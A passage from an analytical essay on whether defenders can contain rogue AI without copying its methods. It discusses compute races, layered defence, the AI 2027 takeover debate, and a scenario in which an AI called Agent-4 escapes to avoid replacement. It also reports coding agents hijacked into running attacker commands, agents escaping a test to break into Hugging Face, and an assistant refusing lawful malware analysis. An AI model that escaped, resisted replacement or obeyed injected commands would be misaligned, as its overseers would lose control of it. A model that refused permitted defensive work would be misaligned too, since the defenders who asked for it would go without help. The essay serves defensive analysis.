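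For any starting lead *L*, the two sides draw level after

*t* = log₂ *L* / (1/*T*ᵣ − 1/*T*ᵈ)

where *T*ᵣ and *T*ᵈ are the doubling times of the rogue AI and the defenders. Because *L* enters only through its logarithm, a much larger lead buys surprisingly little time. Defenders that started with 990 to 1 would gain about 13 months. If they instead slowed the rogue AI so that it doubled every three months, the original lead would last more than six and a half years. If they slowed it to four months, the lead would never shrink. Defenders should therefore use an early lead to limit the rogue AI's growth, even if they can't yet find every copy.

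Actual compute has grown more slowly than the defenders' compute in this example. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, doubling about every six months. It also found that the new capacity added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If the defenders' compute doubled every six months, a lead of 99 to 1 would last only about 20 months.

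The rogue AI's growth is the less realistic part of the example. To catch up after 26 months, it would have to multiply its resources almost 10,000 times. Starting from 150,000 H100 equivalents, it would need about 1.5 billion, a hundred times the world total at the start of 2026. It would run out of machines to rent or steal long before then. A rogue AI could overtake defenders sooner by capturing their machines, since each capture would also weaken the defenders. If the total stayed fixed, doubling every two months would take it from 1 percent to half in about 11 months, but only if the owners failed to stop it in that time.

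#### The lead in skill

Defenders may also have better models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a well-equipped rogue AI could be at least as skilled as the best of them. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap in cybersecurity is somewhat wider. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI safety institute put it at four to seven months in August, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October.

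These gaps don't apply to a rogue AI that escapes from a leading developer or runs on stolen weights, because it would start level with the best models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from OpenAI, so defenders can't count on a months-long lead over every opponent.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explained why the developers who spend most on compute should still reach new capabilities first. In their model, an AI system's performance depends on how much its developer spends on training compute and how efficiently the developer turns that money into performance. Efficiency rises over time as chips and algorithms improve. This makes a given level of performance cheaper to reach (the access effect) and lets the same investment buy a better model (the performance effect). Small developers reach today's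 capabilities later, but by then the largest investors have used the same improvements to reach new ones.

As an example of the access effect, Pilz and colleagues cited an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train to 93 percent accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. For image recognition, algorithmic progress halved the compute needed about every nine months, while the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years. Together, these rates halve the cost of a given capability roughly every six and a half months. At that pace, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would be about three and a half years behind.

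The measured lag of open-weight models is far shorter than that. Those rates come from image recognition, but more importantly, users of open-weight models don't train them from scratch, because a large developer pays for the training and then gives the model away. A rogue AI thus gains more from a single release than from years of falling prices. Pilz and colleagues pointed out that releasing a model's weights lets others overcome the investment barrier and can't be reversed.

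The paper also proposes that the largest investors use their lead for defence, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. A lead of six months gives defenders about six months to find and fix them. The paper lists several limits on this approach. Some tasks have a performance ceiling, and others can catch up once the leaders get close to it. Biotechnology may favour attackers so strongly that even a superior model can't defend against a weaker one. But where AI systems compete directly, as in trading or law, a small advantage in performance may bring outsized rewards (a high value of *m*), which would help whichever side had the better model.

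### Does a six-month lead decide the outcome?

Researchers disagree about how much a lead of a few months is worth. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a misaligned superintelligence eventually kills almost everyone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that in the scenario the attacker's technology advances rapidly while everyone else's defences stay the same. He argued that if the world's strongest AI could turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second strongest could install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings to protect people from biological attack.

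Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a friendly rival could foil any particular method of attack if it prepared carefully. But he thought an aligned AI six months behind a misaligned one would probably lose, because the stronger system might think of a strategy the weaker one had missed or find a way to sabotage the weaker one's countermeasures. He would have been more optimistic if several American companies had stayed within three months of the frontier. Even then, at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expected the alignment tax to put that company more than three months behind.

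Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI could transform the world, replied that a six-month delay "seems fine". Broad physical infrastructure takes years to build, and he thought an AI takeover would take years too. He also saw Buterin's argument as a reason to be happier about a world where only one developer solves alignment, and to oppose merging all developers into a single project.

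They disagree mainly about what would decide the contest. If victory requires factories, robots and power plants, the side that is six months behind can catch up while both are still building. If one unforeseen cyberattack or a successful campaign of persuasion is enough, it may lose before it catches up. At OpenAI's recent rate of growth, a six-month lead means twice the computing power. That gives the stronger side a 67 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, and 97 percent when *m* is 5. Kokotajlo also assumed an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that six months brings far more progress than it does now.

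Both views also apply when the defenders are ahead. If a lead of a few months is decisive, the current lead of closed models over open-weight ones strongly protects against rogue AI built on open-weight models. Kokotajlo accepted something like this when he wrote that misaligned AI might be tolerable as long as the most powerful systems were aligned. If Davidson is right that six months are unimportant because physical construction is slow, this lead protects defenders less than it seems to.

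Commenters on Kokotajlo's post also questioned which side some of the resources would be on. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that in *AI 2027* the defensive technology would have to come from AI systems allied with the attacker, which could fail to produce it or produce poor versions. Lukas Finnveden, who has written about how people could make deals with AI, thought that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils, in which case having more competing AIs wouldn't give humanity more defenders.

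Davidson asked why misaligned AIs would side with each other rather than with some group of humans. People can offer deals openly and back them with legal institutions they are committed to upholding, whereas an AI that is breaking the law to seize power is a less credible partner. One misaligned AI could expose all the others in return for payment. Finnveden favoured trying such deals but thought it less than 50 percent likely that people would credibly offer a large share of future resources, even if doing so could prevent a takeover.

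Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI threatens human survival, doubted that defences would be ready in time. He asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI. His example is weak evidence about how governments would respond to an open attack, because the problem is small and fairly recent, but it illustrates how a society with ample resources can fail to prepare a defence against a known danger.

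### Superior resources and a settlement

A much larger side may also decide that complete victory isn't worth the risk. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, an alternative version of the *AI 2027* scenario, ends this way. It begins in 2026 with the release of an open-source model that can copy itself across cloud services. By November there are about 100,000 rogue AIs. Of these, 70 percent exist to make money and only 3 percent have destructive goals. Governments could eliminate them only by shutting down most data centres, which would cost too much, so they settle for monitoring compute and targeting the most harmful systems first.

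In the scenario, the number of rogue AIs reaches about a million in early 2027, after a more capable model leaks, and 1.7 million by the middle of the year. The rise to a million implies a doubling time of roughly six weeks, faster than in the worked example above, but growth then slows. The scenario allows for a point at which limited computing power and other bottlenecks make further growth difficult.

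In October 2027 a much more advanced system, Agent-4, learns that its developer plans to replace it with a safer one. It escapes, copies itself widely and starts to build a successor, Agent-5. The United States and China respond by building an aligned superintelligence together and introducing secure hardware to cut rogue AI off from computing power. Agent-5 faces an opponent with greater resources, but both sides could destroy each other, so they negotiate, and Agent-5 receives territory in space.

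This story illustrates Christiano's problem of threats. The contest formula can't produce such an ending because it allows each side only to win or lose. Suppose a war has a 20 percent chance of destroying both sides before either wins, and defenders would win 91 percent of the time otherwise. Their overall chance of victory is then about 73 percent. If defeat and destruction are equally worthless to them, they should accept any reliable settlement worth more than 73 percent as much to them as victory. Extra computing power can raise the 91 percent, but it doesn't lower the 20 percent unless defenders use it to make the rogue AI's threats less dangerous.

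The scenario comes with supporting forecasts of how many rogue AIs there might be and how governments might regulate them, but the settlement is a plot choice. A rogue AI without a credible threat would have much less to bargain with, and the defenders would have little reason to trust it to keep an agreement. In the story, they can risk a settlement only because they have an aligned superintelligence and control the hardware, which would let them resist if Agent-5 broke the agreement.

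## Does an attacker's need for only one success outweigh the defenders' scale?

Suppose a rogue AI attacks 1,000 targets and has a 0.1 percent chance of breaching each one. Its chance of breaching at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With 10,000 such targets, it would almost certainly breach at least one. To reduce the risk across 1,000 targets to 1 percent, defenders would have to cut the chance of a breach at each target to about 0.001 percent. The contest formula leaves out this problem, which makes the defenders' scale work against them because they have to protect every data centre, hospital and power station they own.

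The 63 percent figure assumes that the breaches are independent. If all the targets run the same software, an attack may breach either all of them or none. The chance of any breach would then be only 0.1 percent, but a breach would affect every target.

The figure also matters only if a single breach achieves the attacker's goal. In this example the attacker breaches one target on average. If it needs two breaches, its chance of success falls to 26 percent, and if it needs five, to 0.4 percent.

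### One domain that is enough for a takeover

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, proposes a "single domain theorem", which states that attackers defeat the whole defence if they can win in just one domain where winning is enough for a takeover. As a worst-case example, it imagines an AI that escapes from its training environment and persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction. The AI then fires the weapon and threatens to do so again unless people obey.

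The claim is true almost by definition, since a domain counts only if winning there is enough to take over. It is harder to say whether any such domain exists. The Observatory's list of important domains includes long-term planning, hacking, manipulating people and creating new technology, but it acknowledges that nobody knows how strong an AI would have to be in any of them. Planning alone would not let an AI take over. Even in the Observatory's example, the AI must break out, persuade a person, gain control of a weapon and survive the response. If defenders independently stop each of those four steps nine times in ten, all four succeed once in 10,000 attempts.

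An engineered pathogen is a better example, and the Observatory thinks a sufficiently deadly one could plausibly be enough. Once released, it could spread without the attacker having to succeed again.

The claim is useful in practice because it shows that strength in one domain doesn't make up for weakness in another, even though defenders can make up for a weak layer of protection by adding other layers in the same domain. Suppose a single defeat in any of five domains would be enough for a takeover, and defenders have a 2 percent chance of losing in each. Their overall chance of losing is nearly 10 percent, and perfect cybersecurity would only reduce it to about 8 percent. But there are probably far fewer such domains than computers to protect, so defenders could afford to spend heavily on every domain. The Observatory recommends several imperfect layers that cover each other's holes, and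 it leaves open whether attackers or defenders have the overall advantage.

### What happens when both sides spend more

The offense-defense balance can change simply because both sides invest more, even if the ratio between them stays the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed this with a simple model of software flaws. A system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

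*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

as long as neither side looks for more flaws than there are. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 usable ones. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each finds 90, the number drops back to 9, and if both find everything, the attacker has nothing. Growth in spending helps the attacker first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where small armies leave gaps in the line and large ones fill it.

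A lead in resources helps the defender throughout. If there are 100 flaws and the defender finds twice as many as the attacker, the attacker can never expect more than 12.5 usable flaws. If there are *N* flaws and the defender finds *k* times as many as the attacker, that maximum is *N*/(4*k*). To limit the attacker to one expected flaw out of 100, the defender must find 25 times as many. If one flaw is enough for the attacker, even a large lead may not protect the defender until it has found nearly all of them.

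The defender benefits in the end only if it can cover every point of attack and if fully covering a point reliably stops attacks there. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought missile defence would probably fail this test. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of hitting. A quarter of the missiles get through, which is 10 out of 40 or 100 out of 400. The ship can't solve this by firing more and more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Attempts to manipulate people may be more like missiles than like software flaws, since nobody can permanently fix a person's judgement.

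In this model, better AI tools for finding flaws act like extra spending on both sides, so they should help attackers at first and defenders eventually. Defenders would benefit sooner if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws. However, the model assumes that no new flaws appear during the contest and a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. Defenders who find flaws quickly but fix them slowly may stay in the phase that favours attackers.

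### Layers of defence

Defenders can also put several obstacles in front of each target, such as passwords, firewalls and restricted permissions. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculated how many they would need if AI made huge numbers of varied attacks possible. Older worms mostly repeat the same technique, so a defence that stops one copy usually stops them all. AI agents could try something different each time. If each layer fails with probability *p*, there are *n* layers and attackers make *N* independent attempts, the chance of at least one breach is

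*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ

Ten layers that each fail half the time let through one attack in 1,024, close to the 0.1 percent in the opening example. A thousand attacks then have a 62 percent chance of at least one success. Another ten layers cut that chance to about 0.1 percent, and thirty layers in total give the same protection against a million attacks. Each time the number of attacks grows a thousandfold, defenders need only about ten more of these layers to keep the same protection.

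Lohn also considered attackers that learn from their failures. In this version, an attacker eventually breaks every layer, and each layer stays broken for that attacker, but each attempt gives defenders a chance to notice. Suppose a target has 15 layers, each takes about 20 attempts to break, and defenders detect 5 percent of attempts. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that any of them gets through unnoticed is below 5 percent. If defenders double any one of the number of layers, the attempts needed per layer or the detection rate, the chance falls to around one in a hundred million.

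Here the defenders are the ones who need only one success, because an attacker has to go unnoticed almost 300 times in a row. This should matter more to a rogue AI that depends on staying hidden than to a criminal who can try again from another country.

Lohn's results require the layers to fail independently, but an administrator's stolen password might open all of them. If one attack in 10,000 has a way round every layer, there is almost a 10 percent chance that at least one of 1,000 attacks succeeds, no matter how many layers there are. Lohn also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, because defenders might be listening. Copies of a single rogue AI would have more reason to share. The calculation also omits an advantage for defenders, which is that fixing a flaw after one attack stops any other attacker who has found it.

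In the same work, Lohn points out that defenders can slow an attack by limiting data transfers, locking accounts or requiring a person's approval for risky actions. This is one answer to the pressure on defenders to drop human approval and act faster. If a hospital's computers require a human signature before releasing patient records in bulk, a rogue AI that thinks a thousand times faster than the staff still has to wait for the signature or find a way round it. Such delays also annoy users and slow ordinary work, so an organisation will accept only so many of them.

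### Sharing warnings between targets

Layers cost money at every target, and defenders have limited capacity to analyse the warnings they produce. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, built a model of this problem around an "arms race ratio". The ratio divides the effect of a little more attacking AI on the chance of a breach by the effect of a little more defensive AI. Below 1, an extra unit of defence does more than an extra unit of attack. For a single target, before either side has invested in AI, the ratio is

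*R* = *α* / (*δs*)

where *α* is how much the first unit of AI strengthens the attack, *δ* is how effective the defender's AI is, and *s* is how much useful information that AI receives.

In this model, the attacker's AI makes attacks more powerful and weakens existing defences, for instance by learning to evade a detector. The attacker can gain more from weakening defences when there are more of them, so defensive spending can raise the attacker's returns.

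Suppose, using made-up values, that the chance of a breach is 50 percent before anyone uses AI, *α* is 0.5, *δs* is 1, and the attacker's AI initially erodes the defence at a rate of 100 percent per unit. One unit of defensive AI lowers the chance of a breach to 33 percent, but it also makes the attacker's first small investment 78 percent more effective than with no defensive AI. Ten units lower the chance to 8 percent and make that first investment 14 percent less effective than with no defensive AI. In this example, a modest amount of defensive AI gives the attacker more reason to invest than none would, while a large amount gives it less.

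The arms race ratio meanwhile rises from 0.5 to 2 and then to 15.5, which means that the next unit of defence would have much less effect than a unit of attack. The defender's earlier spending still made the target much safer.

Bono also found that the race settles down, provided that the attacker's AI doesn't erode defences too sharply, and that the end point doesn't depend on where the two sides start. This counts against the idea of endless escalation behind the fear of imitation, although both sides may still be spending heavily once the race settles.

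With many targets, the defender's capacity to analyse warnings may have to stretch across all of them. If it divides equally among *N* targets, the starting ratio becomes

*R* = *αN* / (*δs*[1 + *γ*(*N* − 1)])

where *γ* measures how much a warning at one target helps defenders to detect attacks on the others. It runs from 0, when warnings are useless elsewhere, to 1, when they are as useful elsewhere as at the original target. The table gives the ratio when *α*/(*δs*) is 0.5.

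| Number of targets | No sharing (*γ* = 0) | *γ* = 0.1 | *γ* = 0.5 | Full sharing (*γ* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Without sharing, the attacker's advantage grows in proportion to the number of targets. With full sharing, the number of targets no longer affects the ratio, because each target regains the information it lost when the defender spread its capacity thinly. With partial sharing, the ratio never exceeds its single-target value divided by *γ*, however many targets there are. If warnings are half as useful elsewhere, for example, the ratio is at most twice its single-target value.

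Even with full sharing, small risks add up across many targets. If each of 1,000 targets has a 0.1 percent chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 63 percent. Sharing helps by lowering each target's chance of a breach.

It may also reduce the attacker's options. An attack that crosses several systems leaves traces in each, so defenders who combine those traces can push attackers towards simpler and less powerful methods. Bono adds that a determined attacker with a lot to gain would change its tactics and keep attacking the same target. A rogue AI fighting for its survival would probably be this kind of attacker.

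Organisations can share warnings without breaking into anyone's machines or giving their AI new powers. But they may share too little, because each bears the cost of contributing information while others get most of the benefit. They may also spend too much on protecting themselves, because private protection partly just diverts attackers to somebody else. Bono expects both problems, though this is an economic argument added to the model, not a result derived from it. The model takes the level of sharing as given and leaves out its cost.

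Supply-chain attacks are a more serious limit. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, hackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software, and customers installed it. Bono notes that shared warnings can't stop a compromise from passing automatically from a supplier to its customers, and help only when the attacker starts to exploit its access. A rogue AI that corrupted one popular program could compromise thousands of customers before defenders had any warnings to share.

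### Can defenders ever finish fixing flaws?

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, studied how long it takes to make an AI system safe by repeatedly finding and fixing its flaws, such as prompts that get round its safeguards. They assumed that in every round defenders have at least some probability *ε* of finding each remaining flaw, that every fix works, and that later updates never undo it. The reasoning could extend to other software where these assumptions hold.

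If the number of flaws is fixed at *N*, the chance that any remain after *t* rounds is at most *N*(1 − *ε*)ᵗ. With *ε* at 5 percent, 231 rounds are enough to give defenders 99 percent confidence that they have fixed all of 1,000 flaws. For a million flaws, 369 rounds are enough. Fixing a thousand times as many flaws therefore takes only about 60 percent more rounds, which favors defenders who can keep up the work.

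The result is different if new kinds of attack keep appearing. For example, a model that accepts longer inputs allows attacks that were impossible when inputs were short. Defenders may eventually fix each flaw and still always have newer ones left to fix, which a patient attacker can look for. Limiting a system's growth may therefore be as valuable to defenders as testing it.

Defenders can also save time by fixing whole families of flaws at once. Suppose 1,000 possible attacks fall into ten families of 100, and each round tests one attack chosen at random. Fixing attacks one at a time would take about 7,500 rounds on average, while fixing a whole family after each discovery would take about 29.

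Majumdar and Chavan then asked when an attacker would give up. In their model this happens when

*mμ* ≥ *vr* / *c*

where *m* is the rate at which defenders find flaws first and *μ* is the rate at which they repair a breach. On the attacker's side, *v* is the gain for each unit of time that a breach lasts, *r* is how quickly effort turns into discovered flaws, and *c* is the cost of that effort. Defenders can deter an attacker by finding flaws sooner, by repairing breaches faster or by doing some of both. A rogue AI may be very hard to deter, because it pays little for effort if it runs on stolen computers, and it may value a breach enormously if its survival depends on one.

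Fast repair is useful even when deterrence fails. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the chance of a breach was 58 percent whether defenders paid only for discovery or for both discovery and repair, but paying for both cut the average time attackers spent inside by more than half. An attacker that needs only one success may still gain little if defenders remove it within minutes. Fast repair doesn't help with irreversible harm, such as the theft of a model's weights or the release of a pathogen.

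### Trials of AI attackers and defenders

Direct tests of AI against AI are still small. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 contests on Hack The Box, a platform for practising computer security. Two teams had identical vulnerable computers, and each team used one AI agent to defend its own computer and another to attack its opponent's. Every agent used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

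Across the 46 team performances, the defending agent patched at least one flaw in 25 (54.3 percent) and the attacking agent gained initial access in 13 (28.3 percent), a statistically significant difference. But defenders often damaged their own services by changing settings that weren't faulty. When Balassone and colleagues counted only defenders that patched a flaw and kept everything running, the success rate fell to 23.9 percent. When they also required that no attacker got in, it fell to 15.2 percent. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3 percent.

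That doesn't prove that attack and defence were equally easy. Under the strictest criterion, the data fit anything from a defensive lead of about 4 percentage points to an attacking lead of about 30. The attackers had trouble with one of their tools, and people sometimes had to step in. The model is now well behind the best ones. Two of the researchers, Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches, work for Alias Robotics, a company that develops security AI. Each team had only one machine to guard, so the contests provide little evidence about the many-targets problem.

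Still, the contests are useful evidence on whether defenders must copy rogue AI. The defending agents had the administrator's password for their own machine, while the attackers had only its network address. An owner can give a defender the same kind of advantage in real life. The defenders succeeded by repairing a machine they had permission to change, without needing to enter anyone else's.

Trials on two robots support the same conclusion. Mayoral-Vilches (2026) reported in *Certifying Ghosts* that an AI attacker achieved 79 percent of its objectives against an undefended humanoid robot and 75 percent against an undefended robotic lawn mower. With a company's defensive software installed, including an AI agent, these figures fell to 14 and 8 percent. The attacker never gained control of either robot's safety-critical functions. The results also show that defence can work by permitted methods,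 though the company was testing its own product.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

Much of the theory assumes that defenders fix what they find. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026, depends on the same assumption. Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was unusually good at hacking, and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software.

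Glasswing resembles the proposal by Pilz and colleagues that leading developers use their lead for defence. Its participants had this class of model to themselves for only about two months, because in June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). That release had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. If the safeguards held, the participants may have had sole access to the full hacking ability of this class for longer.

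In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders who use such a head start to find 5,000 flaws but fix only 200 are in much the same position as defenders who found and fixed only 200. Glasswing shows that defenders can get early access to a powerful skill without using it to attack anyone, but early access protects people only if the defenders then fix the flaws they find.

Large technology companies can find and fix flaws quickly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) gives the example of Google, which used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google patched the flaw before the faulty code reached the public.

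But attackers need less time than they used to. Mayoral-Vilches cites an analysis of 3,549 flaws for which somebody had written an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). The median time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. The sample leaves out the many flaws that nobody ever exploits, so it overstates the danger from a typical flaw. But a monthly update may come too late to fix the flaws that attackers do want to use.

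Many organisations don't even install updates monthly. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge organizations" and argue that models like Garfinkel and Dafoe's, in which defenders respond to danger by investing, don't describe them. They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent used two-factor authentication. Organisations that neglected security often escaped harm because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI removes that protection by making each additional attack cheaper. Defenders may have vast resources in total, but these don't protect a small firm that has none of them. A rogue AI could use such firms' computers to attack better-defended targets.

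### When the defender becomes a target

Adding defender AI can create new openings for attackers. AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) describes how researchers made coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI run an attacker's commands while the agents were checking outside software for security problems. The tests covered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you*. The agents were in modes that let them approve their own commands.

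The AI Now Institute concluded that organisations shouldn't use such agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. It argued that the weakness comes from the design of language models, so changes to the models won't remove it. It also doubted that human oversight would be enough, since people who have to approve many requests under time pressure tend to do so without checking them carefully.

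The demonstration proves that the attack is possible but doesn't show how often it would succeed against a well-run defence. The Institute's advice may therefore go too far, especially for agents that can read code but can't run commands or reach anything valuable. But the finding weakens the argument from scale. A thousand copies of the same defender AI may share one weakness, and a rogue AI that found it could get into every system they guard. Defenders would be safer with a mixture of models and narrow permissions for each agent, though both would make the defence less convenient to run.

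Safeguards can also get in a defender's way. When Hugging Face's staff asked an AI assistant to help investigate the July break-in, it refused because the attacker's commands and malware looked too much like material for an attack. Milner and Weinberger, who work for the security company Echo, use the episode in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don’t have* to argue that current rules handicap defenders. The refusal is a clear example of an alignment tax, but it doesn't show that defenders need a rogue AI's methods. Studying malware on one's own systems is lawful, and a developer could let its AI help with this when it has checked the defender's identity.

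### AI in real attacks

Attackers already use AI outside the laboratory. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack around thirty organisations at once. AI agents carried out about 80 to 90 percent of the operation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks, though it draws on AI companies' own security analyses.

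People directed that campaign, so it isn't an example of rogue AI. But it shows that AI lets attackers try many targets at once with little human work, which makes them more likely to succeed at least once.

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI safety engineer, drew a more hopeful lesson from the Hugging Face break-in, which did involve rogue agents. She said in the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that very basic engineering practices could have prevented it.

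If she is right, OpenAI could have stopped its agents with ordinary precautions that were already legal, and nobody needed to copy the agents' methods. That is encouraging for cases where a developer still holds the agents in a test environment. It is weaker evidence about a rogue AI that is already at large and can find flaws nobody else has found, because defenders can't patch those flaws in advance, though good practice can limit the damage.

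## What can legal authority and control of infrastructure achieve in place of imitation?

A rogue AI that has escaped from its developer has to run on somebody's computers. Defenders can break into those computers, which copies the rogue AI's method, or they can go to the owner, the hosting company or a court. In network security, programmers have occasionally released worms (programs that spread by themselves) to hunt other worms since the early 1970s. More recently, police have removed malicious software from private computers under court orders.

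### Powers that a rogue AI can't use openly

Courts can give police a warrant to search a computer or delete a program from it. They can order a hosting company to hand over a server, a bank to freeze an account, or a registrar (a company that manages web addresses) to transfer an address to the police. A rogue AI can get some of the same results through hacking, bribery or forged documents. But it has to hide what it did, and the people it tricked can try to undo its actions once they find out.

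Cutting off computing power should work better against advanced AI than against ordinary malware. A program that floods websites with traffic can run on a webcam, while a frontier model needs many expensive chips, and a handful of companies own most of those. A cloud company can usually suspend a customer under its own terms of service, so a government needs a court order only if the company refuses. Finding the right customer is harder, because a rogue AI that pays its bills and spreads its work over hundreds of accounts may look like hundreds of ordinary businesses.

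Freezing a rogue AI's money could stop it from renting more machines. This wouldn't help against an AI that steals computing power, or one that keeps cryptocurrency in a wallet that no company controls.

Governments could also track the chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and using security features that report a chip's location. They mainly wanted to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. The same records would help investigators work out where a rogue AI could be running, although a chip's location doesn't reveal what is running on it. They considered adding location features to chips a fairly tractable technical problem. Enforcing export controls and checking that owners have scrapped their old chips would be harder.

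Governments may be slow to adopt new powers of this kind. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) asked 24 American experts in early 2025 to judge 11 types of legal and policy measures. The experts favored voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions as the least promising, and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. They answered before the AI security incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

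A developer doesn't need a court order to stop agents that it runs itself. Even so, agents that OpenAI was running broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but this helps only if someone notices the problem in time to give the order.

### Worms that hunted worms

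Around 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the research company BBN, wrote an experimental program called Creeper. It moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and displayed a message daring people to catch it. His colleague Ray Tomlinson then wrote Reaper, which travelled across the same network and deleted Creeper. This seems to have worked without serious side effects. But it was a very easy test, because the network linked only a few dozen computers, most at research institutions, and Creeper wasn't malicious.

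The next, much larger test came in August 2003, when a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows. Blaster and its variants affected more than 1.4 million computers. About a week later, an unknown programmer released Welchia, which entered computers through the same flaw, then downloaded and installed Microsoft's fix. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* explained that when too many computers on one network did this at once, the traffic brought the network down.

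Welchia brought web services on 50,000 US Navy PCs to a near standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Blaster, the worm Welchia was meant to stop, hadn't harmed this network because the Navy had already updated its antivirus software to recognise it. The Navy was also about to install Microsoft's fix, which it had been testing first because earlier fixes had caused problems. In September, Welchia also temporarily crippled a State Department system for screening visa applicants, as Naraine (2003) reported in *Welchia Hits State Department Computers*.

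Weaver (2003), a computer security researcher at Berkeley, wrote on the Bugtraq mailing list that the Navy's experience should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. That may be too strong a conclusion from one case. Blaster was expensive too, costing 19 research universities an average of about $300,000 each, and nobody knows how many infections Welchia prevented. But Welchia's author had no way to find out which networks could handle the traffic, and the networks' owners had no chance to refuse.

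Hajime, which appeared in October 2016, caused less visible trouble. Its rival was Mirai, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control) that had taken over webcams and home routers and used them for some of the largest attacks on record. Symantec's *Hajime worm battles Mirai for control of the Internet of Things* (2017) found that Hajime got into devices with the same default username and password combinations as Mirai, plus two more. It then blocked four of the entry points other malware used. About every ten minutes, it displayed a message in which its anonymous author claimed to be "just a white hat, securing some systems". A white hat is a hacker with good intentions.

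Hajime also hid itself and left a backdoor through which its author could run any program on any infected device. Symantec warned that the author could later decide to turn these devices into a massive botnet. Hajime's protection lasted only until the owner restarted the device, which could then be infected by Mirai, by Hajime again or by something else.

Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (2019), counted about 95,000 active devices at Hajime's peak. A typical infection lasted only about five hours. Hajime's author kept adding new ways to break into devices. One of these, taken from a leak of CIA hacking tools, almost immediately doubled the number of active devices. By the time of the paper, Hajime had still not attacked anyone.

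This makes Hajime a useful case for separating methods from drives. Its author copied Mirai's method of entry and later adopted more powerful ones, apparently without adopting Mirai's purpose. But a person controlled Hajime, and the worm had no goals that success could change, so the case provides little evidence about what would happen to an AI that pursued its targets in this way. Hajime also did not defeat Mirai, whose published code became the basis for many later botnets.

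### Takedowns under court order

Police and prosecutors disrupted Emotet, a botnet whose operators used infected computers to install other criminals' malware. Investigators identified about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and January 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. In January 2021, police outside the United States replaced the malware on Emotet servers in their own countries with a file they had written. Infected computers around the world downloaded the file during a routine Emotet update, and it cut them off from the botnet's operators.

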